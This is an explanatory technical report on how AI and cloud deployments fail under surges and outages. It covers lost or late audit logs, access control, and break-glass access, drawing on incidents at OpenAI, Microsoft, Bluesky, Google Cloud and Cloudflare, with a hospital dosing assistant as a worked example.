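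Engineers identified the cause at 3:16, just as customers began to notice. Removing the telemetry service would have fixed the problem, but they needed the control plane to do that and couldn't reach it because the API servers were overloaded. They made the clusters smaller, blocked network access to the administrative interfaces and added capacity to the API servers at the same time. From 3:27, they also moved traffic away from the affected clusters.

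The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm. The API had largely recovered by 5:36 and ChatGPT by 5:45. In some clusters, many services then simultaneously tried to download what they needed to start and hit resource limits, so engineers had to intervene again. ChatGPT and the video service Sora recovered fully at 7:01, and the last of the API's models at 7:38, more than four hours after the first customers noticed a problem.

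Mauskop corrects one detail of OpenAI's account, noting that DNS servers need the API server when they start but not to answer lookups. He suspects that OpenAI ran DNS on the control plane's machines and that the overload or the repair work restarted them, as happened at Render in January 2022. Render then moved DNS to the data plane. When a telemetry service overwhelmed several of Render's control planes in May 2024, customers' services kept running.

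OpenAI's outage resembles a metastable failure because the empty caches and simultaneous downloads both added load, as a sustaining loop does. It doesn't fully match the definition, since the trigger, the telemetry service, kept running until engineers could remove it. OpenAI saw immediate recovery once it regained access to some of the control planes, which suggests that the telemetry service caused most of the overload.

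In the OpenAI outage, the control plane failed first, followed by DNS. The model service then failed because programs could no longer find one another. OpenAI reported no fault in the models themselves. A supporting component failed first in this outage, but a single case can't show how common that is.

OpenAI promised to roll out infrastructure changes in phases while monitoring the health of the clusters and the services on them, and to test its systems by deliberately introducing faults and bad changes. It also promised emergency access to the API servers, a data plane that depends less on the control plane, and better caching and rate limits so that clusters can restart faster.

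### Why language models make surges worse

The calculations so far treat all requests as equal, but a language model's work grows with the number of tokens, the word fragments in which it reads and writes text. The load is therefore roughly

tokens per second = new requests per second × attempts per request × tokens per attempt

All three can rise in the same emergency. *How We Built an LLM Pipeline That Survives Traffic Spikes* (Mundakkapatta, 2026) describes this happening to a system that summarised trouble tickets for a large network operator. The system sent each ticket's log to a model on Azure OpenAI, which limited the operator to a fixed number of tokens per minute.

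In early 2026, a winter storm cut power to more than a million people, and network equipment failed in large numbers. Tickets rose to about six times normal, and each had a longer log because more alarms had gone off, so demand for tokens rose about fifteenfold.

| | Normal day | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries per minute | 40 | 240 |
| Tokens per summary | 3,300 | 8,000 |
| Tokens per minute | 132,000 | 1.9 million |
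| Share of the quota of 250,000 | 53% | 770% |

When Azure began to reject calls, three layers of the operator's software retried them independently but at nearly the same time, so the retries kept hitting the limit together. Mundakkapatta points out that a retry takes few resources in many ordinary services, whereas each repeated generation counts against a token quota the system has already exceeded. The operator had no second model to switch to. Customer notifications stalled, and technicians went back to reading raw logs until staff added capacity and moved traffic to other models by hand, which took several hours.

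This account comes from one practitioner, Mundakkapatta, who calls the figures illustrative estimates that preserve the real proportions, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A monitor that counts only requests would have shown a sixfold rise and missed more than half of the increase in load.

A hospital could face the same combination after a major accident. If three times as many requests arrive and each includes twice as much text from the patient's record, the model has six times as many tokens to process, even before any retries. The Brussels assistant limits the length of attached documents, which caps part of that growth, but the limit is most likely to leave something out when a seriously ill patient has a long record.

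## How do logs get lost?

A telemetry service can bring down the system it measures, as it did at OpenAI, but logs can also disappear while a deployment keeps running normally. Each log entry passes through several programs before anyone can read it, and any of those programs can drop it.

Suppose the hospital assistant drafts an order and the dose-limit check blocks it. The application writes a log entry about the refusal. The entry waits in a buffer, which is temporary space in memory or on disk, until a collector sends it on in a batch with other entries. The batch joins a queue for the store, usually a searchable database. The reader may be a pharmacist, a security analyst or an automatic monitor.

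| Step | What can go wrong | What the hospital notices |
|---|---|---|
| Application | It never writes the entry, or it stops work until the write finishes | Nothing, or a slow assistant |
| Buffer | It fills up and discards either new entries or the oldest ones | Nothing |
| Collector | It crashes with a batch in memory, gives up on a delivery, or keeps only a sample | Usually nothing |
| Queue | A backlog builds up | Entries arrive minutes or hours late |
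| Store | It refuses writes or runs out of space | Searches return too little |
| Reader | Nobody looks, or a monitor treats missing entries as a sign of health | Nothing until someone investigates |

### When events outpace the collector

Suppose an application produces 10,000 log events a second and its collector can send 20,000. A surge then raises production to 50,000. The buffer gains 30,000 events a second, so if it has room for 6 million, it fills in 200 seconds:

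6,000,000 ÷ (50,000 − 20,000) = 200 seconds

From then on, the collector still sends 20,000 events a second, and the buffer discards the other 30,000, or 60%.

Events are delayed before any are lost. If the full buffer keeps old events and rejects new ones, each new event it does accept takes five minutes to reach the store (6,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 300 seconds). A monitor that reads the store is then five minutes behind the application. In a ten-minute surge, the application produces 30 million events and the buffer discards 12 million of them. After production falls back to 10,000 events a second, the backlog takes another ten minutes to clear.

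Doubling the buffer would postpone the losses by only 200 seconds and double the longest delay. ClickHouse, a database company, had a severe form of this problem. According to its *Ensuring reliable OpenTelemetry ingestion at scale* (2026), its internal logging platform takes in 50 million events a second. In the first design, the programs that passed events to the database kept them in memory and crashed within minutes when the database stopped.

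The second design wrote events to disk first. It survived longer outages, but a backlog of one tebibyte (about 1.1 trillion bytes) took around four hours to clear, and new events had to wait behind it. When the delay reached several hours, engineers regularly deleted the backlog of stored events so that they could see current data.

The current design sends events straight to the database and diverts them to cloud storage only when the database cannot keep up. A separate program loads the diverted events later, so new events never wait behind old ones. Engineers tested it by stopping the database for an hour in a region that handles 120,000 events a second. The events went to cloud storage, and the collectors used no more resources than before. The design still has a weakness because ClickHouse's cloud database itself runs on cloud storage, so a complete storage outage would disable both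 the database and its backup. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables components meant to back each other up. ClickHouse decided that copying the overflow to another region would cost too much for such a rare event.

### What sampling leaves behind

Operators also discard logs on purpose. With sampling, the collector keeps a random fraction of events to save money. If it keeps each event with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten relevant events survives is

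1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If a system keeps a random 1% of its log events, it takes 69 relevant events to have an even chance of keeping at least one, and 299 to have a 95% chance. A fault that affects thousands of requests will almost certainly show up in the sample, but a single wrong order probably won't. Sampling is fine for measuring average response times but unsuitable for an audit log.

If the overloaded buffer discards 60% of events independently, at least one of the order's ten events survives 99.4% of the time, but all ten survive only about once in 10,000 cases. Investigators would therefore nearly always find some trace of the order, but rarely its full history. In practice the losses are not independent, because neighbouring events are lost in the same batch, so all ten may disappear together.

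The collector can instead sample whole requests, keeping either all ten events or none. The chance of finding any trace of a particular order then drops to 1%, but the record of each request it keeps is complete. Better still, the collector can keep every request that ended in an error or a blocked dose and sample the rest. This requires holding each request's events in memory until the request ends, which uses more memory just when a surge makes it scarce.

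### Should the application wait for its logs?

When the buffer is full, the application can drop new events or wait for space. Waiting preserves the events but slows the service. In the example above, the collector sends 20,000 events a second, so an application that waits can produce events no faster than that. If each request generates ten events, the application can serve 2,000 requests a second instead of 5,000. Dropping events would lose 60% of them, while waiting would delay 60% of the requests, some of which users will then send again.

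*Application went unresponsive because of log4j2*, a bug report by Venkatesh about the Java logging library Log4j 2, describes an application that stopped responding under heavy logging, with its threads (the parallel strands of work within a program) blocked. This is one user's report, but the same failure could occur in any application that waits for its logger.

The same mechanism contributed to a much larger outage in April 2026 at Bluesky, a social network that went down intermittently for about half its users over roughly eight hours. Calabro (2026), in *April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem*, traces the fault to a new internal service that sent fewer than three requests a second, some of which asked for 15,000 to 20,000 posts at once. Bluesky's software limits how many lookups each request can run at the same time, but engineers had left the limit out for this type of request.

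The lookups opened so many connections to a cache that the machine ran out of ports, the numbers that identify its network connections. Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on the Bluesky public incident write-up* explains that a typical Linux machine has about 28,000 ports for these connections and can't reuse one for about a minute after its connection closes. Two of the large requests within a minute could therefore use them all.

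Logging then made the shortage much worse. The software logged every cache error, and because it made a couple of million cache requests a second, it tried to write millions of log entries a second. Each write blocked a thread until it finished, so the software started more threads, about 1,500 instead of the usual 150. The extra threads used more memory, requests stalled during long memory clean-ups, and the program repeatedly ran out of memory and restarted. After each restart, connections left over from the previous run still occupied the ports, which caused more errors and more log entries.

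Calabro names the missing limit as the root cause. The service had run poorly through the weekend with the same fault before it failed on Monday, and Surfing Complexity notes that the postmortem doesn't make clear what changed that day. The emergency fix gave the connections more addresses, which relieved the port shortage and, in turn, the flood of errors. We therefore can't tell from the outage how much damage the logging did on its own.

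Bluesky's engineers also couldn't identify the cause from the logs, despite their volume. Errors came from every kind of cache, and the company's measurements did not distinguish between the programs making requests, so the engineers did not find the missing limit until Wednesday. Calabro prefers metrics or traces to log entries at this scale. A metric can be a simple counter, which takes up the same space however many errors it counts.

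An application can give audit entries priority over routine telemetry. Suppose audit entries make up 1,000 of the 50,000 events a second in the surge. A collector that can send 20,000 events a second can handle all the audit entries if they have their own buffer and it sends them first. The hospital assistant could then wait for confirmation of the audit entry before placing an order, and drop routine telemetry whenever space runs out.

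### The options in the NIST standard

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute, includes a control, AU-5, for failures of audit logging. According to the text reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, when logging fails an organisation must alert people it has named within a time it has set, and take any further action it has specified. That action can be to overwrite the oldest records, shut the system down or stop producing records. The organisation can also choose to do nothing beyond the alert.

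This basic control applies to systems at all three of NIST's impact levels. NIST also lists five enhancements, but its standard sets of controls include only the first two, and only for high-impact systems.

| Enhancement | What it does | In a standard set? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage warning | Warns staff when log storage reaches a set percentage of capacity | High impact |
| Real-time alert | Alerts staff at once to the logging failures that the organisation has listed | High impact |
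| Traffic threshold | Rejects or delays network traffic above a limit based on log storage | No |
| Shutdown | Stops all or part of the system, or runs it with limited functions, unless another way of logging exists | No |
| Alternate logging | Provides another way of logging when the main one fails | No |

Shutting the system down is the strictest way to protect the record, but NIST's guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure*, lets organisations decide that a logging failure is not severe enough to justify stopping their core work. Alternate logging is a compromise. According to Open Security Architecture's *AU-15 Alternate Audit Logging Capability*, it may cover only part of what the main system records. For example, the hospital could write signed orders and blocked doses to a separate disk until the main log recovers.

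AU-5 leaves the organisation to decide most of its response to a logging failure. A hospital that overwrites its oldest log records during every surge can comply, as long as it chose that response in advance and alerts the right people. The alert is the only fixed requirement, and it can't be sent unless something detects the failure.

### Microsoft's missing security logs

In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of the security logs that its cloud customers use to spot intruders. The loss began around 23:00 UTC on 2 September, according to the company's preliminary review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* gives the review's technical explanation.

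A change meant to fix a limit in the log collection service introduced a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other indefinitely. The deadlock occurred when a monitoring agent, the program that gathers logs on a machine, received rapidly changing instructions about where to send logs while it was uploading them. The agent could then no longer send anything, but it kept collecting events and saving them in a local cache. Once the cache was full, the agent overwrote the oldest events. Restarting the agent broke the deadlock and uploaded the events still in the cache.

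The buffer in the earlier example holds 6 million events, or ten minutes of logs at 10,000 events a second. If the collector deadlocks and sends nothing for three days, a restart would recover only the last ten minutes.

Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September but took two more weeks to introduce a workaround, which was to restart the agents or servers periodically. Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* reports that Microsoft told customers the loss lasted from 2 to 19 September. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024) lists dates for each service, and several of those periods are longer.

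| Service | Affected records | Dates in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entra (accounts and sign-in) | Sign-ins and account activity | 5 September to 3 October |
| Sentinel (security monitoring) | Security alerts | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Monitor | Diagnostic logs | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Healthcare APIs | Diagnostic logs for exchanging health records | 7 to 20 September |
| Azure Logic Apps | Platform logs | 8 to 20 September |
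| Azure Trusted Signing | Signing logs | 8 to 27 September |
| Power Platform | Minor discrepancies in reports | 9 to 19 September |
| Azure Virtual Desktop | Application logs | 14 to 29 September |

Every gap in this list begins on or after the day Microsoft detected the fault. Early detection therefore did little for customers, because the company had no quick way to stop the loss. It eventually fixed the problem by rolling back a service change, its vice-president John Sheehan told Cybersecurity Dive.

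The failure was hard to see because customers' services stayed up throughout and the agents performed all their other functions normally. The agents also deadlocked gradually, so the logs thinned out instead of stopping. Microsoft had followed its safe deployment procedures, but they did not catch the fault. The company promised to monitor the health of its logging system and close gaps in its end-to-end tests.

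Business Insider reported no evidence of attacks stemming from the loss, but the missing sign-in records are among the first places an investigator would look for it. The loss also caused Microsoft to undercharge Trusted Signing customers. Invoices based on a log can't be used to check it independently, because usage missing from the log is also missing from the invoices. Some customers may not have known about the loss, since security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of two affected companies that Microsoft had not notified.

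### Late, hidden and unread records

Records can also survive but be unusable during an incident. In March 2023, an automatic update cut off 50–60% of the machines at Datadog, a company that stores and displays other companies' telemetry. The rest kept running, but customers saw pages without any data. *Failure is inevitable*, an account of the outage by de Vesine, Thomas and Kowalewski, attributes the empty pages to a design that waited for complete data before showing any.

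The system was designed to wait briefly for late data so that monitors would not raise false alarms. If a monitor counts a customer's running servers and half the reports are late, for example, half the servers will seem to be down. In the outage, however, a large part of the data was not going to arrive soon, and the system withheld the rest. For the hospital, a display of blocked doses would be more useful if it showed the entries that had arrived and the share still missing.

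Datadog also lost some data permanently. Some of its machines confirmed receipt before they had copied the data elsewhere, so the sender did not send it again, and the only copy was lost when the machine failed. Other machines stayed up but could not pass their data on, and their buffers overflowed. Datadog now saves data to disk on arrival and lets some services process live data before the backlog. De Vesine and colleagues report 30% fewer significant incidents affecting customers' monitors, though they caution that incident counts are an incomplete measure because incidents are rare and unpredictable.

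A late record can be as harmful as a lost one if someone needed it to act. WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) describes a failure in a background task that delivered Microsoft 365 telemetry to the company's security monitoring. The failure lasted 56.5 hours, from a Saturday afternoon in January until late on Monday. Only some of the detections depended on the task, but an intruder whom those detections would have caught could have acted unnoticed during that time.

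Even a complete and timely log is useless until someone reads it. In 2023, a state-linked group broke into email accounts hosted by Microsoft and took more than 60,000 emails from the US State Department. Cybersecurity Dive reports that federal officials discovered the intrusion by reviewing their logs and then told Microsoft. According to Digitpatrox, Microsoft supplied the detailed logs they relied on only to customers who paid for its premium audit product, so other customers could not have found the intrusion this way. Unread logs are a greater risk with AI agents because an agent can take many actions before anyone reads the record of the first.

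### What an AI deployment needs to record

An ordinary web log contains the time, the user, the type of request and whether it succeeded. If a physician later asks why the assistant recommended three times the usual dose, such a log will show only that the request succeeded. To reconstruct the answer, the hospital also needs:

- the exact version of the model and its settings, because an update can change the answer to the same question
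- the full prompt, including the standing instructions that the physician never sees
- the retrieved data as the model received it, such as the patient's weight with its recording date and the text of each guideline
- every tool call, meaning each request the model made to another program, with its inputs and result
- the verdict of each filter and check, together with the version of its rules

The log should store the retrieved data itself, not just a link to the patient's record, because staff may have corrected the weight since the data was retrieved. It should also record any check that did not run, so that nobody mistakes a missing verdict for an approved dose.

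Full prompts take up too little storage to justify leaving them out of logs, at least in a hospital. If every conversation in the Brussels assistant's first five months had attached the maximum length of documents once, those documents would total about 750 million characters, or less than a gigabyte. Privacy is a more serious objection, because a log with full prompts is a second copy of sensitive medical records and needs access controls at least as strict as those on the original.

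The hospital also has to log changes to the assistant itself, but its supplier's software may not record them, and a buffer or backup can't protect an entry that was never written. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a gap in Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. In August 2025, four administrative actions left no entry in the audit log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged: changing an agent's authentication, changing its logging settings, sharing it and publishing it. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, switched off the logging of its conversations and extracted its data without leaving a record of those changes or of the conversations.

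### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must make it possible to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and the organisations that use the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, so it leaves open whether other systems must log prompts or retrieved documents.

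The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed these duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on 27 July, before most of the high-risk obligations were due to apply on 2 August. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety law.

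The National Law Review counts medical devices among the embedded products. An assistant that recommends doses may well be a medical device, and if it also needs an outside safety assessment, the later date applies. A European hospital that installs such an assistant in 2026 could then use it for almost two years before the Act requires the hospital to keep the logs.

### How to notice that logs are missing

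The most direct way to detect losses is to number the entries. If the store receives entries 4,016, 4,017 and 4,020 from one machine, two are missing or late. The application has to assign the numbers before any point where an entry can get lost. Deliberate sampling also leaves gaps, so audit entries need their own sequence. Numbering can't reveal an entry that the application never wrote, and if a machine sends nothing after entry 4,020, no later number will show that entries are missing.

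Heartbeats detect when a machine's logs stop arriving entirely. Each machine writes a heartbeat to its log every minute, and the monitor raises an alarm when three in a row fail to arrive. The heartbeat must travel through the same buffer, collector and queue as the logs. In Microsoft's case, heartbeats sent by a separate route could have kept arriving for weeks, because the agent was running and only its uploads had stopped. But heartbeats are poor at detecting partial loss. If 5% of entries disappear at random, the chance that any three heartbeats in a row all go missing is only 1 in 8,000.

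Planted test events check the whole logging path, including whether the application writes the entry at all. Someone performs a known action, then looks for its record where a reader of the log would look. Datadog Security Labs found the gaps in Copilot Studio by creating an agent, changing its settings and searching the audit log 24 hours later. In the hospital, the daily test order with an excessive dose can test both the dose check and its logging. If the check blocks the order but no entry appears, the check is still working and the logging has failed.

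A single test can easily miss partial loss. If 5% of entries disappear at random, one test a day has a 5% chance of detecting the loss that day, while hourly tests have a 71% chance (1 − 0.95²⁴). Test orders should use a fictitious patient and be labeled as tests, so that nobody dispenses the drug or counts the order in the hospital's statistics.

Operators can also compare totals from independent sources. If the pharmacy received 412 signed orders from the assistant and the audit log contains 398, 14 entries are missing or late. To diagnose delays, rsyslog's *Diagnose an action backlog or disk queue* recommends recording the queue's length, whether it is growing, and the age of its oldest item. The oldest item's age will reveal when a short queue is stuck.

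Success messages are less reliable than any of these checks. A collector often queues an event and reports success before delivering it. ClickHouse had to switch off one such queue because it hid the database's errors from the component meant to react to them.

Tests also have to continue after a repair. Microsoft restored logging for all four types of action in Copilot Studio by October 2025, and Datadog Security Labs confirmed that the entries appeared. In November, a repeat of the test produced no entries for two of the four types. In March 2026, entries for those two still appeared only occasionally or not at all, and Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

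## What happens to access control during an outage or a surge?

Access control determines in advance what people and programs may do, while an audit log records what they did. Access control consists of four controls, each of which can fail while the other three work.

| Control | What it decides | What it depends on | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Who is asking | Identity provider, certificates, clocks | Authorised staff can't sign in |
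| Authorisation | Whether that person may do this | Policy store and cached copies of it | Old permissions stay in force, or every request waits |
| Quota | How much they may use | A counter that all servers share | The limit disappears, or it blocks everyone |
| Network isolation | Which machines a program can reach | Network rules and the control plane that distributes them | A forbidden route stays open and nobody notices |

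The identity provider checks a user's password or badge and issues a token, which the user's software then sends with each request. The policy store is the database that lists who may do what.

Clocks and certificates are easy to forget because they work for months without attention. Each token carries an expiry time, which the server checks against its own clock. A server whose clock runs ten minutes fast therefore rejects a new five-minute token, while one whose clock runs slow accepts expired tokens. A certificate, the file one machine uses to prove its identity to another, also expires. If nobody renews it, every connection that relies on it fails at the same time, including connections to any backup that uses it.

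### Who loses access first?

When sign-in fails, people who have already signed in can often keep working for a while. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026) describes a nearly three-hour incident on 11 March in which some users couldn't log in, but the API, which other companies' programs use, kept working. FeedBagel's *Claude.ai Service Outage* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a database had become very slow after routine maintenance, which stopped people from signing in to some products or renewing an earlier sign-in.

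During another incident, on 15 April, new logins to Anthropic's programming tool failed, but people who were already logged in could still use it, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026). Programs that call the API can also get authentication errors, as happened during a 78-minute incident on 28 April, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026).

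How quickly users lose access depends on how long their tokens last. If the hospital's tokens last eight hours and expire at evenly spread times, a three-hour failure of the identity provider locks out three-eighths of the physicians who were signed in. With one-hour tokens, it locks out all of them within the first hour. But many physicians sign in when their shift begins, so their tokens expire together. If the day shift signs in at 7:00 with eight-hour tokens and the identity provider fails at 14:30, the whole shift loses access at 15:00, and the physicians who arrive to relieve them can't sign in either.

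A major accident creates a similar problem even when no system has failed. The hospital calls in extra staff, who all try to sign in within a few minutes, and some may have no account or the wrong permissions for the ward they are helping.

### Why a slow policy store does more damage than a dead one

A server gets an immediate error when a policy store is dead and can turn to a backup, but it waits when the store is slow. LiteLLM describes this problem in its gateway, which passes requests to many companies' models and checks quotas, cached data and spending in Redis, a fast database, on nearly every request. When Redis is down, the gateway falls back on its main database. It is harder to handle a Redis that still accepts connections but takes 20 to 30 seconds to time out on each operation.

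To calculate the difference, suppose a gateway has 200 workers that each handle one request at a time, and a backup lookup takes 20 milliseconds.

| State of the main store | Time per request | Requests the gateway can check per second |
|---|---|---|
| Dead, error after 1 millisecond | 21 milliseconds | About 9,500 |
| Slow, timeout after 25 seconds | 25.02 seconds | 8 |
| Slow, timeout cut to 100 milliseconds | 120 milliseconds | About 1,670 |

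At 1,000 requests per second, the slow store stops more than 99% of the traffic, while nobody notices the dead store. A shorter timeout fixes most of the problem. A circuit breaker, which stops querying a store for a while after several failures, fixes nearly all of it if the backup can handle the full load.

Another LiteLLM failure began when the main database became unreachable. The gateway's attempt to reconnect froze the whole program, typically for 30 to 120 seconds. Kubernetes, which regularly checks whether each program is responding, then killed it, so a brief database fault became a full outage of the gateway. LiteLLM fixed the problem in April 2026. In May it offered customers a way to run the management of keys, sign-on and audit logs separately from model requests, because a single management request can scan millions of database rows. These are the vendor's own accounts, but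 the mechanism applies to any gateway that handles management and model requests in one program.

Quotas need their own fallback. If ten servers share a limit of 250,000 tokens a minute and lose the shared counter, each could enforce the full limit, but that would permit 2.5 million in total. If each enforces a tenth of the limit instead, the total stays within it, but a server that receives most of the emergency department's requests will refuse many of them while the other nine have spare capacity. Urgent requests also get no priority under a quota unless the hospital reserves part of it for them.

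### How long should a server trust a cached permission?

A server that caches permissions can keep working when the policy store is down, but it also keeps accepting revoked permissions until the cache expires. If the cache lasts an hour, a physician can work through an outage of up to an hour, but a dismissed employee can also keep access for that long.

A one-hour cache preserves most users' access for less than an hour of an outage, because the entries have already aged when the outage begins. An entry that the server fetched 50 minutes earlier lasts only ten more minutes. If the entries' ages are evenly spread, half the users lose access within 30 minutes and all of them within the hour. Even on a normal day, a dismissed employee can keep access for up to 60 minutes.

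The hospital can get a better trade-off by setting two time limits instead of one. The server refreshes each permission every few minutes, but if the permission store doesn't respond, the server keeps using the old copy until a later deadline.

| Rule | Outage that every cached user survives | Longest access after withdrawal, normal day | Longest access after withdrawal, outage |
|---|---|---|---|
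| No cache | None | None | None, since nobody gets in |
| Fetch again after 60 minutes | None guaranteed | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Refresh every 5 minutes, expire after 65 | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Refresh every 5 minutes, expire after 8 hours | 7 hours 55 minutes | 5 minutes | 8 hours |

The third rule survives an hour's outage, and on normal days it removes a dismissed employee's access twelve times as fast as the second rule. It also sends twelve times as many requests to the policy store, but for the roughly 1,000 people who used the Brussels assistant, that would be only three or four requests per second. The servers should refresh at slightly random times so that they don't all query the store at once when it comes back.

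Cached permissions can have different lifetimes for different actions. The hospital might let physicians read guidelines using a permission up to eight hours old, place orders using one up to an hour old, and change the dose table only after a fresh check. It can also send its servers a short list of blocked accounts by a separate route, to shut out a stolen account while the policy store is down. Neither measure helps people whose permissions the server has never fetched, such as a physician on her first day, or a server that restarts with an empty cache.

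### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google customer, reproduces Google's full report on an outage that began in access control. A control plane checks whether each request to a Google Cloud API is authorised and within quota. The core program for these checks, Service Control, runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a regional database.

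On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. The code couldn't handle a missing value. Engineers released it region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared, and none did during the release. The code also lacked a feature flag, a switch that would have let engineers turn on the check for a few projects at a time.

At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields was inserted. Google's report doesn't specify who or what inserted it. Google copies quota policies around the world almost instantly, so the blank fields reached every region within seconds. Service Control read them, crashed, restarted, read them again and crashed again.

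Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had built an emergency switch, the "red button", to turn off the new check. It was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40. The smaller regions began to recover first.

In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they needed at startup. They lacked randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before retrying, and the maximum wait roughly doubles after each failure. If 6,000 programs each wait a random time of up to a minute, the database receives about 100 requests a second instead of 6,000 in one second. Google had to limit restarts by hand and send some traffic to other databases, and its central US region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

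The outage also disabled Google's status page, so the company posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

Releasing the code carefully gave little protection because the data that triggered the fault reached every region at once. Google promised to send out such data gradually, leaving time to detect problems. Since its engineers needed ten minutes to find the cause, even a 15-minute pause after the first region might have confined the outage to that region. Google also promised feature flags, randomised backoff and monitoring that works when Google Cloud is down.

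Google's other main remedy is to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open. Failing open on quota checks would probably allow some excess use, but doing so on authorisation checks could let a stranger read patient records. Google doesn't specify in its report which checks the change covers.

### How Cloudflare's logins failed with it

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites and checks logins for other companies, reported trouble seven minutes after Google's crashes began. In *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, Hartman and Desai (2025) blame an outage at an outside cloud provider. They don't name the provider, but the timing matches Google's outage.

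The link between the two was Workers KV, a store from which many Cloudflare products read their settings, permissions and identity data. Its copies around the world relied on one central store, part of which ran at the outside provider. About 90% of requests to Workers KV failed for roughly two and a half hours, and most of those that succeeded were for cached data.

Cloudflare Access, which checks who may open a company's internal applications, refuses a login if it can't fetch the policy or the user's identity. During the outage, all its identity-based logins failed, but programs using service tokens and machines using certificates could still connect. At a hospital in this position, automated data transfers would have continued while physicians were unable to log in.

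Hartman and Desai also describe several less obvious effects:

- Changes to user identities didn't reach Access, and some customers' identity providers may have needed a manual resynchronisation afterwards. Until then, a person whose account the customer had just deleted could have remained on Cloudflare's list.
- Some administrators' sessions stayed open but failed to save their command logs, so access outlasted its audit trail.
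- An emergency override for disconnecting Cloudflare's program on employees' computers didn't work, because it depended on Workers KV too.
- Every request to Cloudflare's AI model service failed, since the service gets its configuration and routing from the same store.

Engineers deliberately relaxed one control, Cloudflare's Turnstile, which distinguishes people from bots and gives each visitor who passes a token that should work only once. To avoid blocking visitors, they switched off part of the validation. Turnstile continued to detect bots, but Hartman and Desai acknowledge that an attacker could have reused an old token during that time.

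Locked-out employees' computers also kept trying to register, and the extra requests strained several Cloudflare locations, including São Paulo and Atlanta, which slowed or broke some ordinary web traffic. When the store came back, services refilling their caches ran into rate limits. Cloudflare has since been building a tool to bring parts of the store back in stages, so that login services can start first.

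According to Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025), the company had moved from several storage providers to one earlier that year to reduce complexity and inconsistent data. It knew this was riskier but accepted the risk until it had built its own storage. The outage happened before that storage was ready.

### When organisations route around their own protection

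A control that fails closed protects an organisation only as long as people don't bypass it. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file caused another Cloudflare outage, and Access again failed closed. Cloudflare (2025) reports that no one whose login failed reached the application they were trying to use, and that changes to access settings either failed or spread very slowly.

Some of Cloudflare's customers then stopped routing their website traffic through Cloudflare. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes Aaron Turner of IANS Research, who estimated that several high-profile sites went without Cloudflare's protection for about eight hours. Cloudflare's firewall blocks many common attacks, and Turner suspects that some developers had relied on it instead of securing their own software. An attacker watching a site could have seen from public DNS records that the protection was gone.

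Many other customers wanted to switch away from Cloudflare but couldn't, because the portal they needed was down or because Cloudflare also ran their DNS. Their sites stayed offline, while those that could switch were exposed without Cloudflare's protection.

Krebs on Security doesn't report how many sites were involved or any confirmed break-in. One company that Turner advised saw a huge increase in logged traffic and was still trying to separate attacks from noise. If a site's attacks are normally filtered out, its staff may have no practice recognizing them. An intruder who got in while the protection was down could have stayed after it returned.

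Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber suggested that organisations ask what they had switched off and for how long, who approved the emergency changes, and whether they had a plan to undo them. Temporary permissions tend to outlive an emergency because removing them is a separate task that comes when everyone is tired and the service works again. If each incident produces 20 temporary permissions and staff remember to remove 90% of them, two remain. After ten incidents, people or programs hold 20 permissions that nobody would approve today, and no error message reveals them.

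### How break-glass access should work

Staff will look for a way around a broken control, so preparing one in advance is safer. Break-glass access is emergency access that bypasses the normal permission system and leaves a record for review. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass, which are easy to use but hard to use unnoticed. The hospital needs it for engineers repairing the system and for clinicians treating a patient whose record they can't normally open.

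A few named people should hold emergency access for repairs, each with a separate credential so that the record shows who acted. With several holders, the hospital is more likely to reach at least one, though a holiday or a flood can keep them all away at once. The hospital can require two holders to act together for an action as dangerous as changing the dose table.

Break-glass access is useless if it fails along with the system it is meant to bypass. Cloudflare's override failed in this way, and in December 2024 OpenAI's engineers knew how to end their outage but couldn't reach the control plane to do it. Google's red button worked even though the program it controlled was crashing everywhere. The hospital's emergency route should not depend on the hospital's identity provider, policy store or DNS. Less obvious dependencies include a password vault behind the normal login, a phone network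 that delivers security codes, and a chat system where someone must approve the request. The surest way to find them is to switch off the identity provider during a drill and try to get in.

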